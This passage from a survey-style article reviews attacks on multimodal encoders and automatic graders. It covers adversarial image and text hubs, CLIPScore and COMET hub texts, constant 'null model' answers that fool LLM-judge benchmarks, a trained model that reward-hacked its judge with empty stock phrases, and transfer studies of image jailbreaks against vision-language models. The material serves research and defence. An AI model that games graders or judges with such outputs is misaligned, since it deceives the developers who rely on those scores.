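With s = 0.219, this gives 0.22 for one sample query, 0.40 for ten and 0.46 for a hundred, compared with the limit of 0.468. Zhang and colleagues also found little improvement in practice after about 100 queries.

### The modality gap

Image-text encoders put images and texts in separate regions of the shared space, so ordinary photographs are not near the centre of the texts. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this separation the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*, and measured it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. In CLIP, where every embedding has length 1, they found a distance of 0.82.

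In their explanation, an untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of the embedding space. Embeddings from an untrained ResNet had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with one another. Each random initialization produces a different cone, so the image and text embeddings start out apart.

Training then keeps CLIP's image and text embeddings apart. When Liang and colleagues moved the two groups closer together, the loss rose, but at higher temperatures closing the gap lowered it. They also trained two CLIP models from scratch, one with the usual initial gap and one with almost none. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in the first and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the second, so both the starting point and the training seem to affect its final size.

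Other researchers dispute this account. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated an ideal case without the causes earlier papers had proposed and still found a gap, which it attributes to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further explanations, including too little training and a mismatch in how much information images and captions contain. But *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports no gap in low-dimensional experiments with a contrastive loss.

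Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, worked out how training could leave a gap between images and texts even though perfect overlap would give the lowest loss. The loss is already close to zero once every image is clearly closer to its own caption than to the others, whether or not the two groups overlap. In their analysis, training first flattens each group along the direction of the gap, until all images share one coordinate in that direction and all texts share another. The pull of each text towards its own image then cancels the push away from images in general, so the gap remains. The proof assumes that the encoders' outputs start as two tight, distant clusters, and that push and pull later balance for every item.

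A gap like this should hardly affect ordinary searches. If g is the vector between the two centres and is perpendicular to all other differences, then Pythagoras' theorem gives, for any ordinary image x and text y,

‖x − y‖² = ‖g‖² + (squared distance in the remaining directions).

Every ordinary image has the same penalty ‖g‖², so the gap does not change their ranking. An adversarial image can avoid the penalty by crossing to the text side of the gap. This would explain how the gap can have little effect on accuracy and still help an attacker.

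Researchers also disagree about whether the gap does harm. Chowers and colleagues call it a bug, because shrinking it made models' outputs more stable under small changes to the embeddings without reducing accuracy. Herzog and Wang, in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, consider it reasonable. They found no harm to tasks that compare images only with other images, and note that attempts to narrow the gap have not brought consistent gains. Liang and colleagues found that widening the gap raised CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 90.8%, while narrowing it raised accuracy on satellite photographs from 54.1% to 56.5%. These tests of ordinary accuracy don't show whether the gap makes hubs easier to create.

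The distance between the centres also explains only part of the low scores of matching pairs. For embeddings of length 1,

1 − (average matching cosine) = ½‖g‖² + ½D,

where D measures how much the differences between matching images and texts vary around g. In CLIP, matching pairs score about 0.3, which is 0.7 short of a perfect match, and ½‖g‖² is 0.34. In ImageBind, the average similarities imply ‖g‖² = 0.292 + 0.219 − 2 × 0.014 = 0.483, where 0.292 is the average cosine between two images and 0.014 the average between an image and an unrelated text. Half of that is 0.24, out of a shortfall of 0.69. The centres therefore account for about half of the shortfall in CLIP and a third in ImageBind. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) makes a similar split and argues that the part not due to the centres is the better predictor of how well a model matches images with texts.

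### CLIPMasterPrints

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, made the first master images for CLIP. They suspected that an image unlike any real photograph could match many captions better than the right photographs do. To find one, they minimised

L(x) = −min over c in C of cos( f(x), g(c) ),

where C is a set of captions, f the image encoder and g the text encoder. Each step improves the image's score on whichever caption it currently matches worst.

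Maximising an image's lowest score across captions can give a different result from aiming at the mean caption embedding. Suppose two captions have the embedding (1, 0), a third has (0, 1), and the right image for each scores 0.5. An image in the mean direction scores 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45, so it ranks below the right image for the third caption. An image that maximises the lowest score gets 0.71 on all three captions and ranks above the right image for each, although its average is lower (0.71 instead of 0.75).

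Freiberger and colleagues tried three search methods. The first was gradient descent from random pixels with no limit on the change, which produced images that people cannot recognise. The second was projected gradient descent from a real photograph with a budget of 15/255, which left visible artefacts. The third was the evolutionary search from the fingerprint attack, using Stable Diffusion's image decoder to generate candidates. This search needs no access to the model's weights, but it has to score many images. One experiment took 18,000 rounds of about 31 images each.

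They made master images for the titles of ten famous paintings and others for the names of 25 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of real validation images that scored lower against their own class name than the master image did.

| Search method | Cosine with the ten titles | Real images outscored, 25 target classes | Real images outscored, 975 other classes |
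|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from random pixels | 0.54 to 0.55 | 99.92 | 87.3 |
| Projected gradient descent from a photograph | 0.45 to 0.49 | 99.76 | 88.6 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.32 to 0.38 | 97.92 | 74.0 |

The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. The best master image outscored 1,249 of the 1,250 validation photographs (99.92%), which included 50 per class.

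The 87.3% shows that the image also works on class names that weren't used to make it. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to similar meanings among the class names. In a separate test, they optimised images on half of the specific terms under "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument", and the images scored almost as well on most of the other half. Another possible reason is that a sample of 25 class names should already give a fair estimate of the mean direction of all of them. In ImageBind, for example, the formula for sampled queries gives 0.44 for a sample of 25, close to the limit of 0.468.

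Neither explanation means that a master image matches every possible text. Freiberger and colleagues also scored the master images made for the paintings against the caption "Random noise image", which they had left out of the optimisation. The strongest master image scored 0.24, while an image of actual random noise scored 0.28.

Blurring any part of a master image lowered its scores on the target captions by between 0.1 and 0.2, so the pattern that matches them is spread over the whole picture rather than divided into a separate patch for each caption. The image's embedding also lies outside the region where those of ordinary images lie. The master image made from a photograph still looked much like the photograph, but their embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.29. Pairs of unrelated photographs averaged 0.47 in the CLIP transformer that Liang and colleagues measured, though that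 was probably a different version of the model.

The attack weakened only gradually as the number of targets grew. Even when Freiberger and colleagues targeted all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once, the master images scored as well as or better than most real images.

To test whether the modality gap was responsible, they moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, closing about half of the distance between the centres. The best master image then outscored only 3.2% of the real images, down from 99.92%. But they had optimised that image for the original embeddings. A new master image optimised for the altered model outscored 63.2%, which is a fairer measure of how well a master image can still do. The results support a link with the gap but suggest that other causes matter too.

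Freiberger and colleagues then attacked a convolutional CLIP encoder and two newer image-text models, BLIP and SigLIP. The master images clearly outscored the real images on BLIP and SigLIP, and roughly equalled them on the convolutional encoder. They made new images for each model, so the results are evidence that the models share a vulnerability, but not that an image made for one model works on another.

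### Adversarial hubs in search engines

A search engine's users would probably notice an unrecognisable image among their results. Zhang and colleagues therefore started from ordinary images and sounds, such as an advertisement that someone wants to promote, and turned them into hubs with small changes. They aimed directly at the mean direction:

1. Take 100 sample queries, scale their embeddings to length 1 and compute the mean c.
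2. Choose any image x to promote.
3. Use projected gradient descent to find a perturbation v that maximises cos( f(x + v), c ), with ‖v‖∞ ≤ 16/255.
4. Add the altered image to the collection and search with new queries.

The collection held 5,000 MSCOCO photographs with five captions each, and all 25,000 captions served as queries. A perfect search engine would rank each photograph first for its own five captions. With ImageBind, the strongest natural hub came first for 102 captions, while an adversarial hub came first for 21,136.

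The table gives the percentage of captions for which the right photograph or the hub came first, averaged over 100 hubs for each encoder. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP adds sound to images and text.

| Encoder | Right photograph first, without a hub | Right photograph first, with a hub | Hub first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4 | 10.9 | 85.1 |
| OpenCLIP, transformer | 48.5 | 11.3 | 84.4 |
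| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 28.3 | 1.4 | 97.6 |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8 | 8.8 | 62.0 |

A single hub takes only one place in the results, so someone who looks through the first ten would still usually find the right photograph. With ImageBind, the right photograph was in the first ten for 81.0% of captions before the attack and 79.8% after it. An attacker would have to add several hubs to push it out of the first ten.

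The choice of target mattered far more than the perturbation budget. The hub came first for 62.8% of captions at a budget of 8/255, 85.1% at 16/255 and 91.5% at 64/255. When Zhang and colleagues aimed at the embedding of the most central real caption instead of the mean embedding, the rate fell to 11.8%. This supports the algebra, because a real caption's embedding also contains whatever is particular to that caption, which does not help the image match other captions.

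A hub matches almost every query only if the queries are of the kind in the attacker's sample. Hubs built from video captions came first for 35.8% of the MSCOCO captions, compared with 10.6% for hubs built from descriptions of sounds and 4.8% for those built from descriptions of birds. These collections have different centres, so an attacker needs at least a rough idea of what users search for.

An attacker can also choose to make a hub less universal. Zhang and colleagues sorted the captions into 1,000 clusters of similar meaning and made hubs for single clusters. These hubs ranked first for every caption in their target cluster, but for only 8.6% of the others. Captions on one subject resemble each other more, so the length of their mean, s, is larger and an image can get closer to all of them, which helps to explain the perfect score within the cluster. A correction designed for natural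 hubs works well against universal hubs but is largely ineffective against these.

The attack also works on audio. When audio clips were searched by description, hubs were the top result for 52.2% of queries with ImageBind and 58.0% with AudioCLIP. One altered recording of a barking dog matched descriptions of classical concerts and jazz.

Hubs did much worse when the query was itself an image. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, one per species, a hub ranked first for only 5.5% of image queries with ImageBind and 4.1% with the OpenCLIP transformer. It ranked in the top ten for about 90%, but ten places are a twentieth of this small collection. Zhang and colleagues suggest the modality gap explains the difference. In a text search, the photographs competing with the hub are all across the gap from the query, while in an image search they are on the same side as the query. A similarity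 high enough to win a text search may therefore be too low to win an image search.

### Transfer of hubs between encoders

In all these tests, the attacker had full access to the encoder. To measure transfer, Zhang and colleagues used three of the four encoders as surrogates and the remaining one as the victim. They also tried a search with no surrogate but with 100,000 queries to the victim allowed. The table gives the percentage of MSCOCO captions for which the hub ranked first.

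| Victim | Hub made on the victim | Hub made on the other three encoders | Hub made by querying the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1 | 76.9 | 0.7 |
| OpenCLIP, transformer | 84.4 | 76.2 | 0.7 |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0 | 0.2 | 4.6 |

The two transfer rates are high because ImageBind extends the OpenCLIP transformer to more kinds of data and keeps its core visual encoder. When either model is the victim, the other is among the surrogates, so the attacker has in effect optimised against the victim's own image encoder. Under the stricter rule that Huang and colleagues apply to X-Transfer, this would count as close to a white-box attack.

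For the other two victims, the transferred hub came first for at most 0.2% of captions. That is above the 0.02% expected from random ranking, but too low to be useful to an attacker. The ResNet-50 encoder is the clearest example of models sharing a vulnerability without attacks transferring between them. It was the easiest of the four to attack directly, but hubs made on the other three almost never worked on it. Zhang and colleagues report that the transferred hubs moved towards the centre of the victim's text embeddings, but not far enough to outrank the real photographs.

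Three surrogates are a small pool, and two of them may share an encoder, so a hub computed on a larger and more varied pool might transfer better. X-Transfer used a pool of 64 and made nine unseen encoders prefer a chosen caption for most images, though that is easier than outranking 5,000 photographs for thousands of captions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an image search application from Pinecone, a company that sells databases for embeddings. The application uses a proprietary version of CLIP, so they made the hubs using the OpenCLIP transformer. In the collection of 200 bird photographs, the hubs came first for 7.5% of queries and were among the first five for 31.7%.

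The 7.5% is not comparable with the 76% above, because these queries were images. On the surrogate, the OpenCLIP transformer, the hubs ranked first for 4.1% of image queries and in the first five for 61.0%. They ranked first more often on Pinecone's system than on the surrogate, but reached the first five only about half as often. Pinecone's encoder was also less accurate. Without a hub, it ranked a photograph of the right species first for 25.4% of queries, compared with 59.5% for the OpenCLIP transformer. Its weaker matches may have been easier for the hubs to outrank. The test shows some transfer to a commercial system whose exact encoder the attacker did not know, though that encoder belongs to the same family as the surrogate.

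## Single texts that automatic graders score highly, 2024 to 2026

The hubs in the previous section were images and sounds that matched almost any text query. A text can also be a hub that matches almost any image, and it can mislead automatic graders as well as search engines. Developers use these graders to compare models, filter training data and reward models during training, because human ratings are slow and expensive. If one fixed text gets a high grade whatever the task, a model can get good grades by outputting it every time.

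### Grading captions by cosine similarity

Older metrics for image captions compare a machine's caption with captions that people wrote for the same image. CLIPScore, the metric that Hessel and colleagues built on CLIP, needs only the image and the caption:

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 · max( cos(c, v), 0 ),

where c is the caption's embedding and v the image's. Cosines between images and captions rarely exceed 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1. A caption with a cosine of 0.3 scores 0.75, and a captioning system's score is the average over all its captions.

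CLIPScore agrees fairly well with human judgments. On one set of expert ratings, its rank correlation with the experts was 0.51, compared with 0.45 for SPICE, an older metric that was given human captions for comparison. When one of two human captions was wrong for the image, CLIPScore gave the correct one a higher score 99.3% of the time. When both were correct, it gave the higher score to the one most human raters preferred only 56.5% of the time, not much better than guessing. These tests used captions written by people or ordinary captioning systems, so they could not show how CLIPScore rates text designed to score well.

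Dataset builders also use the same cosine to select training data for future encoders. The makers of LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion image-text pairs, used an OpenAI CLIP model to discard pairs with a cosine below 0.28. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, found that many of the surviving captions repeat words printed in the image. Erasing the printed text lowered the average cosine from 0.336 to 0.297, while erasing random areas of similar shape lowered it only to 0.326. Repeating printed words is a poor reason for a high score, but such a caption scores highly only with its own image, whereas a hub text does so with nearly every image.

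### How to find a hub text

Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, searched for hub texts in three steps:

1. Scale the embeddings of 5,000 MSCOCO photographs to length 1 and average them, since the mean is the best direction to aim for, as it was with image hubs.
2. Turn this vector into words. They trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their embeddings, had it write 4,096 texts for the mean vector, and kept the one with the best average score.
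3. Refine the text token by token. The search tries every token in the vocabulary at a randomly chosen position, keeps the best few versions of the text, and continues until no replacement helps.

The last step resembles the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues, but it measures every candidate's score instead of estimating it from a gradient. The attacker therefore needs only the encoder's outputs, but needs a great many of them. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the search made 382 replacements in a 23-token text and took about three and a half hours on eight graphics cards.

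The finished texts are strings of unrelated words, word fragments and punctuation. The three published examples all contain "photo" or "photographer", which fits almost any picture in these collections. Deguchi and colleagues suspect that the frequency of such words in CLIP's training data contributes to the high scores. During the search, the text's embedding moved across the modality gap, from the region of ordinary texts towards the middle of the image embeddings.

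### Results on ten encoders

The table compares each encoder's hub text with human captions. The win rate is the percentage of cases in which the hub text scored higher. The MSCOCO test photographs were new but came from the same collection as those used in the search, while nocaps is a separate collection with a wider range of objects.

| Encoder | MSCOCO, human | MSCOCO, hub | Win rate | nocaps, human | nocaps, hub | Win rate |
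|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.759 | 0.842 | 78.6 | 0.758 | 0.814 | 71.1 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 0.639 | 0.649 | 54.7 | 0.623 | 0.622 | 49.5 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 0.654 | 0.701 | 67.7 | 0.631 | 0.663 | 62.6 |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 0.748 | 0.782 | 60.1 | 0.740 | 0.729 | 44.3 |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 0.771 | 0.825 | 65.9 | 0.759 | 0.716 | 35.4 |
| LAION ViT-g/14 | 0.721 | 0.747 | 58.2 | 0.714 | 0.680 | 38.4 |
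| Apple DFN2B ViT-L/14 | 0.722 | 0.814 | 76.6 | 0.712 | 0.737 | 56.8 |
| Apple DFN5B ViT-H/14 | 0.838 | 0.974 | 83.9 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 51.1 |
| Apple DFN5B ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 0.837 | 1.023 | 90.0 | 0.841 | 0.814 | 41.1 |
| AltCLIP | 0.635 | 0.643 | 52.1 | 0.623 | 0.628 | 51.8 |

On MSCOCO, the hub text beat the human average on all ten encoders, with an average win rate of 69%. On nocaps, it beat the human average on only five encoders, with an average win rate of 50%. The nocaps result is still remarkable for a meaningless string competing with captions written for each image, but the drop suggests that success depends partly on knowing what kind of images the grader will see.

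The hub text for the 378-pixel Apple encoder had the highest win rate on MSCOCO and one of the lowest on nocaps. This encoder also agrees best with human ratings among the ten, as Deguchi (2026) pointed out in the talk *260624_NLP-colloquium*, so a good match with human ratings does not protect a metric from hub texts.

The quality of the search matters too. An older version of the search, which kept only one candidate text at a time, reached 0.732 on ViT-B/32, below the human captions. On nocaps, its texts scored below the human average on every encoder.

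Deguchi and colleagues also added hub texts to search collections in which the query is an image and the results are captions. They measured top-1 precision, the share of searches that rank a correct caption first. With the 378-pixel Apple encoder on MSCOCO, inserting one hub text cut precision from 70.4% to 41.1%. This 29.3-point drop was the largest among the five encoders in the main test. On ViT-B/32, precision fell only from 50.5% to 44.2%, even though the hub text outscored human captions in 78.6% of cases. A hub text lowers precision only when it ranks first, which is harder than outscoring a typical caption, as it was for image hubs. Inserting a random caption instead left precision unchanged.

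They then inserted 1,000 copies of the same hub text. All copies have the same score, so a correct caption can stay in the first 1,000 results only if it outscores the hub text. With the Apple encoder, the share of correct captions in those results fell from 99.7% to 24.2%, so the hub text outscored about three quarters of them. A search engine that removes duplicates would avoid this larger loss but not the loss of first place.

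All these results come from a separate search on each encoder, as do those for SigLIP 2, an eleventh encoder with a different training loss that the appendix adds. The text found for SigLIP 2 scored 0.406 on MSCOCO, compared with 0.381 for human captions, and cut top-1 precision from 69.4% to 54.2%. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how a text found for one encoder scores on another, so the experiments are evidence of a common vulnerability but not of transfer. This matters in practice because Deguchi suggests combining several models as a countermeasure, which would work best if hub texts do not transfer.

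### An earlier hub text for translation

*Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text* (2025), by Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai, extends a method that began as a contest entry. In early 2025, a workshop in Japan invited researchers to fool automatic graders of translation. Deguchi remembered a search database that kept returning the same odd entries whatever the query, and his team won by submitting a single text as the translation of every sentence.

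Deguchi and colleagues targeted COMET, a translation metric that Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained to predict human ratings. COMET embeds the original sentence, the machine translation and a human translation as vectors, and a small neural network turns the three vectors into a score. Because the score is not a cosine, there is no simple formula for the highest-scoring vector, so Deguchi and colleagues found it by gradient descent. They then decoded and refined it much as they later did for CLIP.

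They built each hub text using test data from the 2023 WMT translation competition and tested it on data from 2024. The table compares the hub texts with M2M100, a small translation model that translated each sentence individually. The chrF metric counts the short character sequences that a translation shares with the human translation.

| Output | English to Japanese, COMET | chrF | English to German, COMET | chrF |
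|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 translations | 71.4 | 21.4 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| Best vector | 91.1 | none | 97.1 | none |
| Text decoded from it | 61.3 | 4.2 | 46.6 | 16.3 |
| Text after refinement | 79.1 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 12.6 |

No known text scores close to the best vector. Requiring real tokens therefore protected COMET somewhat, especially in German, where the finished text scored only 1.8 points higher than M2M100. The decoded Japanese text was fluent but scored lower than M2M100, and refining it raised its score but turned it into gibberish. Even a simple metric like chrF, which compares characters, immediately detects these texts. CLIPScore has no equivalent check, because an image and a caption have no characters in common.

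M2M100 is a weak competitor, but the Japanese hub text, with 83.1 points, would also have ranked above at least six of the sixteen systems in the 2023 competition, where the best scored 88.2. That ranking is inflated because the search for the text used the same test set. In 2024, the organisers used COMET to help choose which systems human raters would see, so a high-scoring hub text could have taken a real system's place in the human evaluation.

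Deguchi and colleagues also tried the Japanese text on three other language pairs, where it scored 60.7 to 63.4. They describe this as generalising across languages, but M2M100 scored higher on all three, at 66.0 to 75.6. The test used only one version of COMET, so it measures transfer between tasks, not between models.

### Constant answers and benchmark judges

Many developers use a large language model to grade another model's answers. This judge reads a question and one or more answers, then outputs a score or picks the better answer. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested such judges with a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every question.

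A GPT-4 model was the judge on three benchmarks. Answers that praised their own quality or told the judge to choose them won less than 1% of comparisons in the published examples. The next attempt was an answer laid out like part of the judge's grading form, which made the judge confuse the real question and answers with invented ones. It also had a prefix found by random search, which repeatedly changes some tokens and keeps the changes that improve the result.

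| Benchmark | Hand-written text | With optimised prefix | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score from 1 to 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The first row slightly overstates the null model's success because AlpacaEval adjusts win rates to offset judges' preference for long answers, which helps a short cheating text. Without the adjustment, the null model won 76.9% of comparisons, still far above the best verified model's 51.3%.

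Zheng and colleagues call their texts transferable because they searched for them without using the benchmark's own questions. For AlpacaEval, they optimised the prefix on ten public instructions and then tested it on 805 others. The texts are universal over inputs but not over every grading format, since each benchmark got a text written to match its own format.

Here too, the judges shared a vulnerability, but the hand-written text transferred poorly from GPT-4 to the two Llama models tested. Its win rate was 76.8% with GPT-4 as the judge, 2.9% with Llama-3-8B and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B. A new random search on each Llama model raised the rates to 95.4% and 95.1%. Llama-3-70B agrees with human raters about as often as GPT-4 does, so poor grading in general does not explain its vulnerability.

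### Near-empty answers on many judges

A simpler attack gives better evidence of universality across models. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered it by accident while training a model with rewards from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B. The judge compared each answer with a correct reference answer and replied yes or no. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and eventually consisted only of stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, but the judge kept marking them correct.

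Zhao and colleagues then tried ten fixed responses on a range of judges. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were stock phrases or words that introduce a solution. None contained an answer, so any response a judge accepted was a false positive. The table gives false-positive rates in percent over five collections of questions, from school arithmetic to general science. The last column gives each judge's rate for one of the ten responses, a single English sentence.

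| Judge | Average, ten responses | Worst case | Average, one fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 92.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 34.8 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 | 22.8 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 | 1.9 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 13.8 |
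| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 | 1.9 |

The fixed sentence fooled every judge in the table at least occasionally, although nobody had optimised it for any of them. It fooled three of the ten on more than half of the questions. One of the three, Qwen2.5-72B, is closer to a surrogate than a victim because it was the judge that had originally rewarded such phrases. The sentence worked about as well on the other two, both Llama models, which are true victims. It worked on 14% to 35% of questions with the commercial models, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones.

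A judge that rarely accepts empty responses on one subject may accept them more often on another. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of the empty responses on a general set of questions but 28.2% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, accepting 10.4% on the general set and 3.6% on AIME.

Larger judges were sometimes easier to fool than smaller ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, false positives were rare at 0.5 billion parameters, common at 1.5 to 3 billion, rarer at 7 to 14 billion and common again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model was hard to fool only because it was a poor judge, with almost no agreement with human raters.

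When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. The judge may have been solving the problem itself and comparing its own solution, instead of the response, with the reference. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate on NaturalReasoning, a collection of open-ended questions, fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

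### What retraining changed

Zhao and colleagues also trained judges to reject empty answers. They took 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had used to train a judge and added 20,000 first sentences cut from longer solutions, all labelled as wrong. On average, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on this data accepted the ten test responses 0.1% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter one accepted them 0.8% of the time.

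Most of that improvement came from training on the original 160,000 answers, not from the new examples. Multi-sub RM, the judge in the last row of the table, started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and learned from those answers alone. Its average was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. Adding the new examples reduced the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9% and lowered accuracy only slightly. On VerifyBench, a public test of judges, the new judge graded 94.5% of ordinary answers correctly, compared with 95.0% for Multi-sub RM.

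The new judges also rejected blank spaces and punctuation marks, which look nothing like the added sentences, so they had learned more than a list of forbidden phrases. But the ten responses were fixed in advance, and in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, Llama-3-70B resisted a fixed text almost perfectly until they ran a new search against it. Retraining may also be only a partial fix, since *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) reports that retraining COMET on synthetic data did not fully remove its blind spots.

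## From a fooled encoder to a fooled system, 2023 to 2026

A search engine that ranks images by cosine similarity uses the embedding directly, so an attacker who controls the embedding also controls the ranking. A vision-language model processes the embedding much further before it answers a question, and each extra step can weaken an attack or change its effect.

### How an image reaches a language model

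A vision-language model usually has three parts. The image encoder divides the picture into small squares called patches and outputs a vector for each one. A connector, typically a small neural network, converts these vectors into the same form as the language model's word embeddings. The language model processes the converted vectors together with the words of the question and produces an answer one token at a time.

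The connector can shrink some changes to an embedding and magnify others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it doubles the first entry of a vector and multiplies the second by 0.1. A perturbation that shifts the embedding by (0, 3) then shifts the language model's input by only (0, 0.3), while one that shifts the embedding by (1, 0) shifts the input by (2, 0). If the two factors were swapped, the first perturbation would have the larger effect, even with the same encoder.

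A perturbation that gets through the connector may make the answer wrong without making it match the attacker's target, which is much harder. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) measured both outcomes for perturbations made for individual pictures. They fooled Claude 3.5 in 67% of cases but steered it to the chosen description in only 26%. For M-Attack, an older method, the figures were 52% and 7%. X-Transfer's universal perturbations also spoiled many captions but produced text that only loosely matched the target.

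### A search across more than 40 models

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for images that make a model answer harmful requests. The attacker submits a complete picture alongside a question. "Universal" is used slightly differently here, to mean that the same picture works with many different questions.

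They studied more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. Most belonged to Prismatic, a collection that pairs a few image encoders with a range of language models, which lets researchers vary one part at a time. For each of 30 models, they optimised an image by gradient descent and then tried it on the others. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and how useful the answers were, so an image that only produced nonsense did not count as a success.

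Every image worked on the model it was made for but on no other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Schaeffer and colleagues then optimised images on groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight, including with new requests, but on no model outside its group. Attacking eight models together took about as many steps as attacking one.

This is stronger evidence against easy transfer than Meade and colleagues' test of text suffixes, because here the attack always succeeded on its own surrogate.

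Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer between very similar models. The four models shared the same encoder, language model and randomly initialised connector. One was trained on a single dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus additional ones. An image made for the first model scored about 87.5% on it. On the other three, the image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.

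Transfer also weakened as a single model continued training. Researchers made an image for a model after one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of the same model. On the version trained for three passes, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.

Another pair of models began with identical parts but had different training schedules. In the first, the connector and language model trained together from the start. In the second, the connector trained alone at first, with the language model fixed. An image made for the first model did not work on the second at all. Because the connector-only stage in effect gives the connector a different starting point, Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that how image information enters the language model is critical for transfer. This fits the invented example above, in which the same change to an embedding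 has different effects through different connectors.

They then used these related models as surrogates for one another. Attacks developed on eight models closely related to the victim were almost as successful as direct attacks, except against the model with the two-stage schedule. An attacker would rarely have eight close relatives of a private model, but a developer who publishes many versions of a model might provide them.

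Their other explanation is that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. By their estimate, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens and about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images of the size they used. A search that large can easily find an image that exploits the peculiarities of one model, or of eight. But the number of options cannot be the whole explanation, because X-Transfer's perturbations transferred between encoders even though they had 25 options for each of about 150,000 colour values, or roughly 10²¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations. An attack that only has to disturb an embedding probably transfers more easily than one that has to produce a particular kind of answer.

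The study also questioned an earlier report of successful transfer by Niu and colleagues, who had counted an attack as successful whenever the answer did not begin with a stock refusal. Niu and colleagues gave no success rates without the attack, and one of the models they had attacked gave nearly the same answer to a published example when Schaeffer and colleagues removed the image. Schaeffer and colleagues said they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, which might have given quite different results, and they did not claim that transferable images are impossible.

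### Attacks that reached commercial models

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, responded directly to that study. They restricted the search to patterns that survive random changes of position, size and angle, and rewarded answers for having the intended meaning rather than matching exact words. They computed a single image on one open model and tested it on models from other families, including three commercial ones. On new requests, it succeeded more often on average than earlier gradient-based attacks.

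This supports the idea that too much freedom hinders transfer, and suggests that an attacker may not need many surrogates. But the commercial models were GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all among the smallest in their families, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, worked on perturbations that an attacker can add to any picture. The aim was to make commercial models describe the result as if it were a chosen target image, such as a photograph of a cat. For a target image t, they want the perturbation v that minimises

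E[ L( f(x + v), f(t) ) ], with ‖v‖∞ ≤ 16/255,

where L measures the difference between the two descriptions and E is the average over pictures x and victim models f. Lu and colleagues used several open encoders as surrogates and minimised the difference between embeddings instead.

Perturbations made for one picture tend to fail on others because they exploit details of that picture. In one published example, a perturbation from an earlier method used local shadows to suggest a cat and stopped working on a different image. Optimising over many pictures avoids this but makes each step noisier, because the picture, the part of it and the part of the target are all chosen at random. Lu and colleagues compared each picture with several views of the target at every step. Averaging over m independent views divides the variance due to the choice of view by m, so four views halve the typical error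 from that choice.

Their method also concentrates on the parts of a picture that already resemble the target. It starts from a perturbation prepared on many other targets, which let it do about as well in 50 steps as it did in 300 without that start. On pictures not used in the optimisation, it beat the best earlier universal method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0. These are the clearest results for universal perturbations on commercial models, although each target needs its own perturbation.

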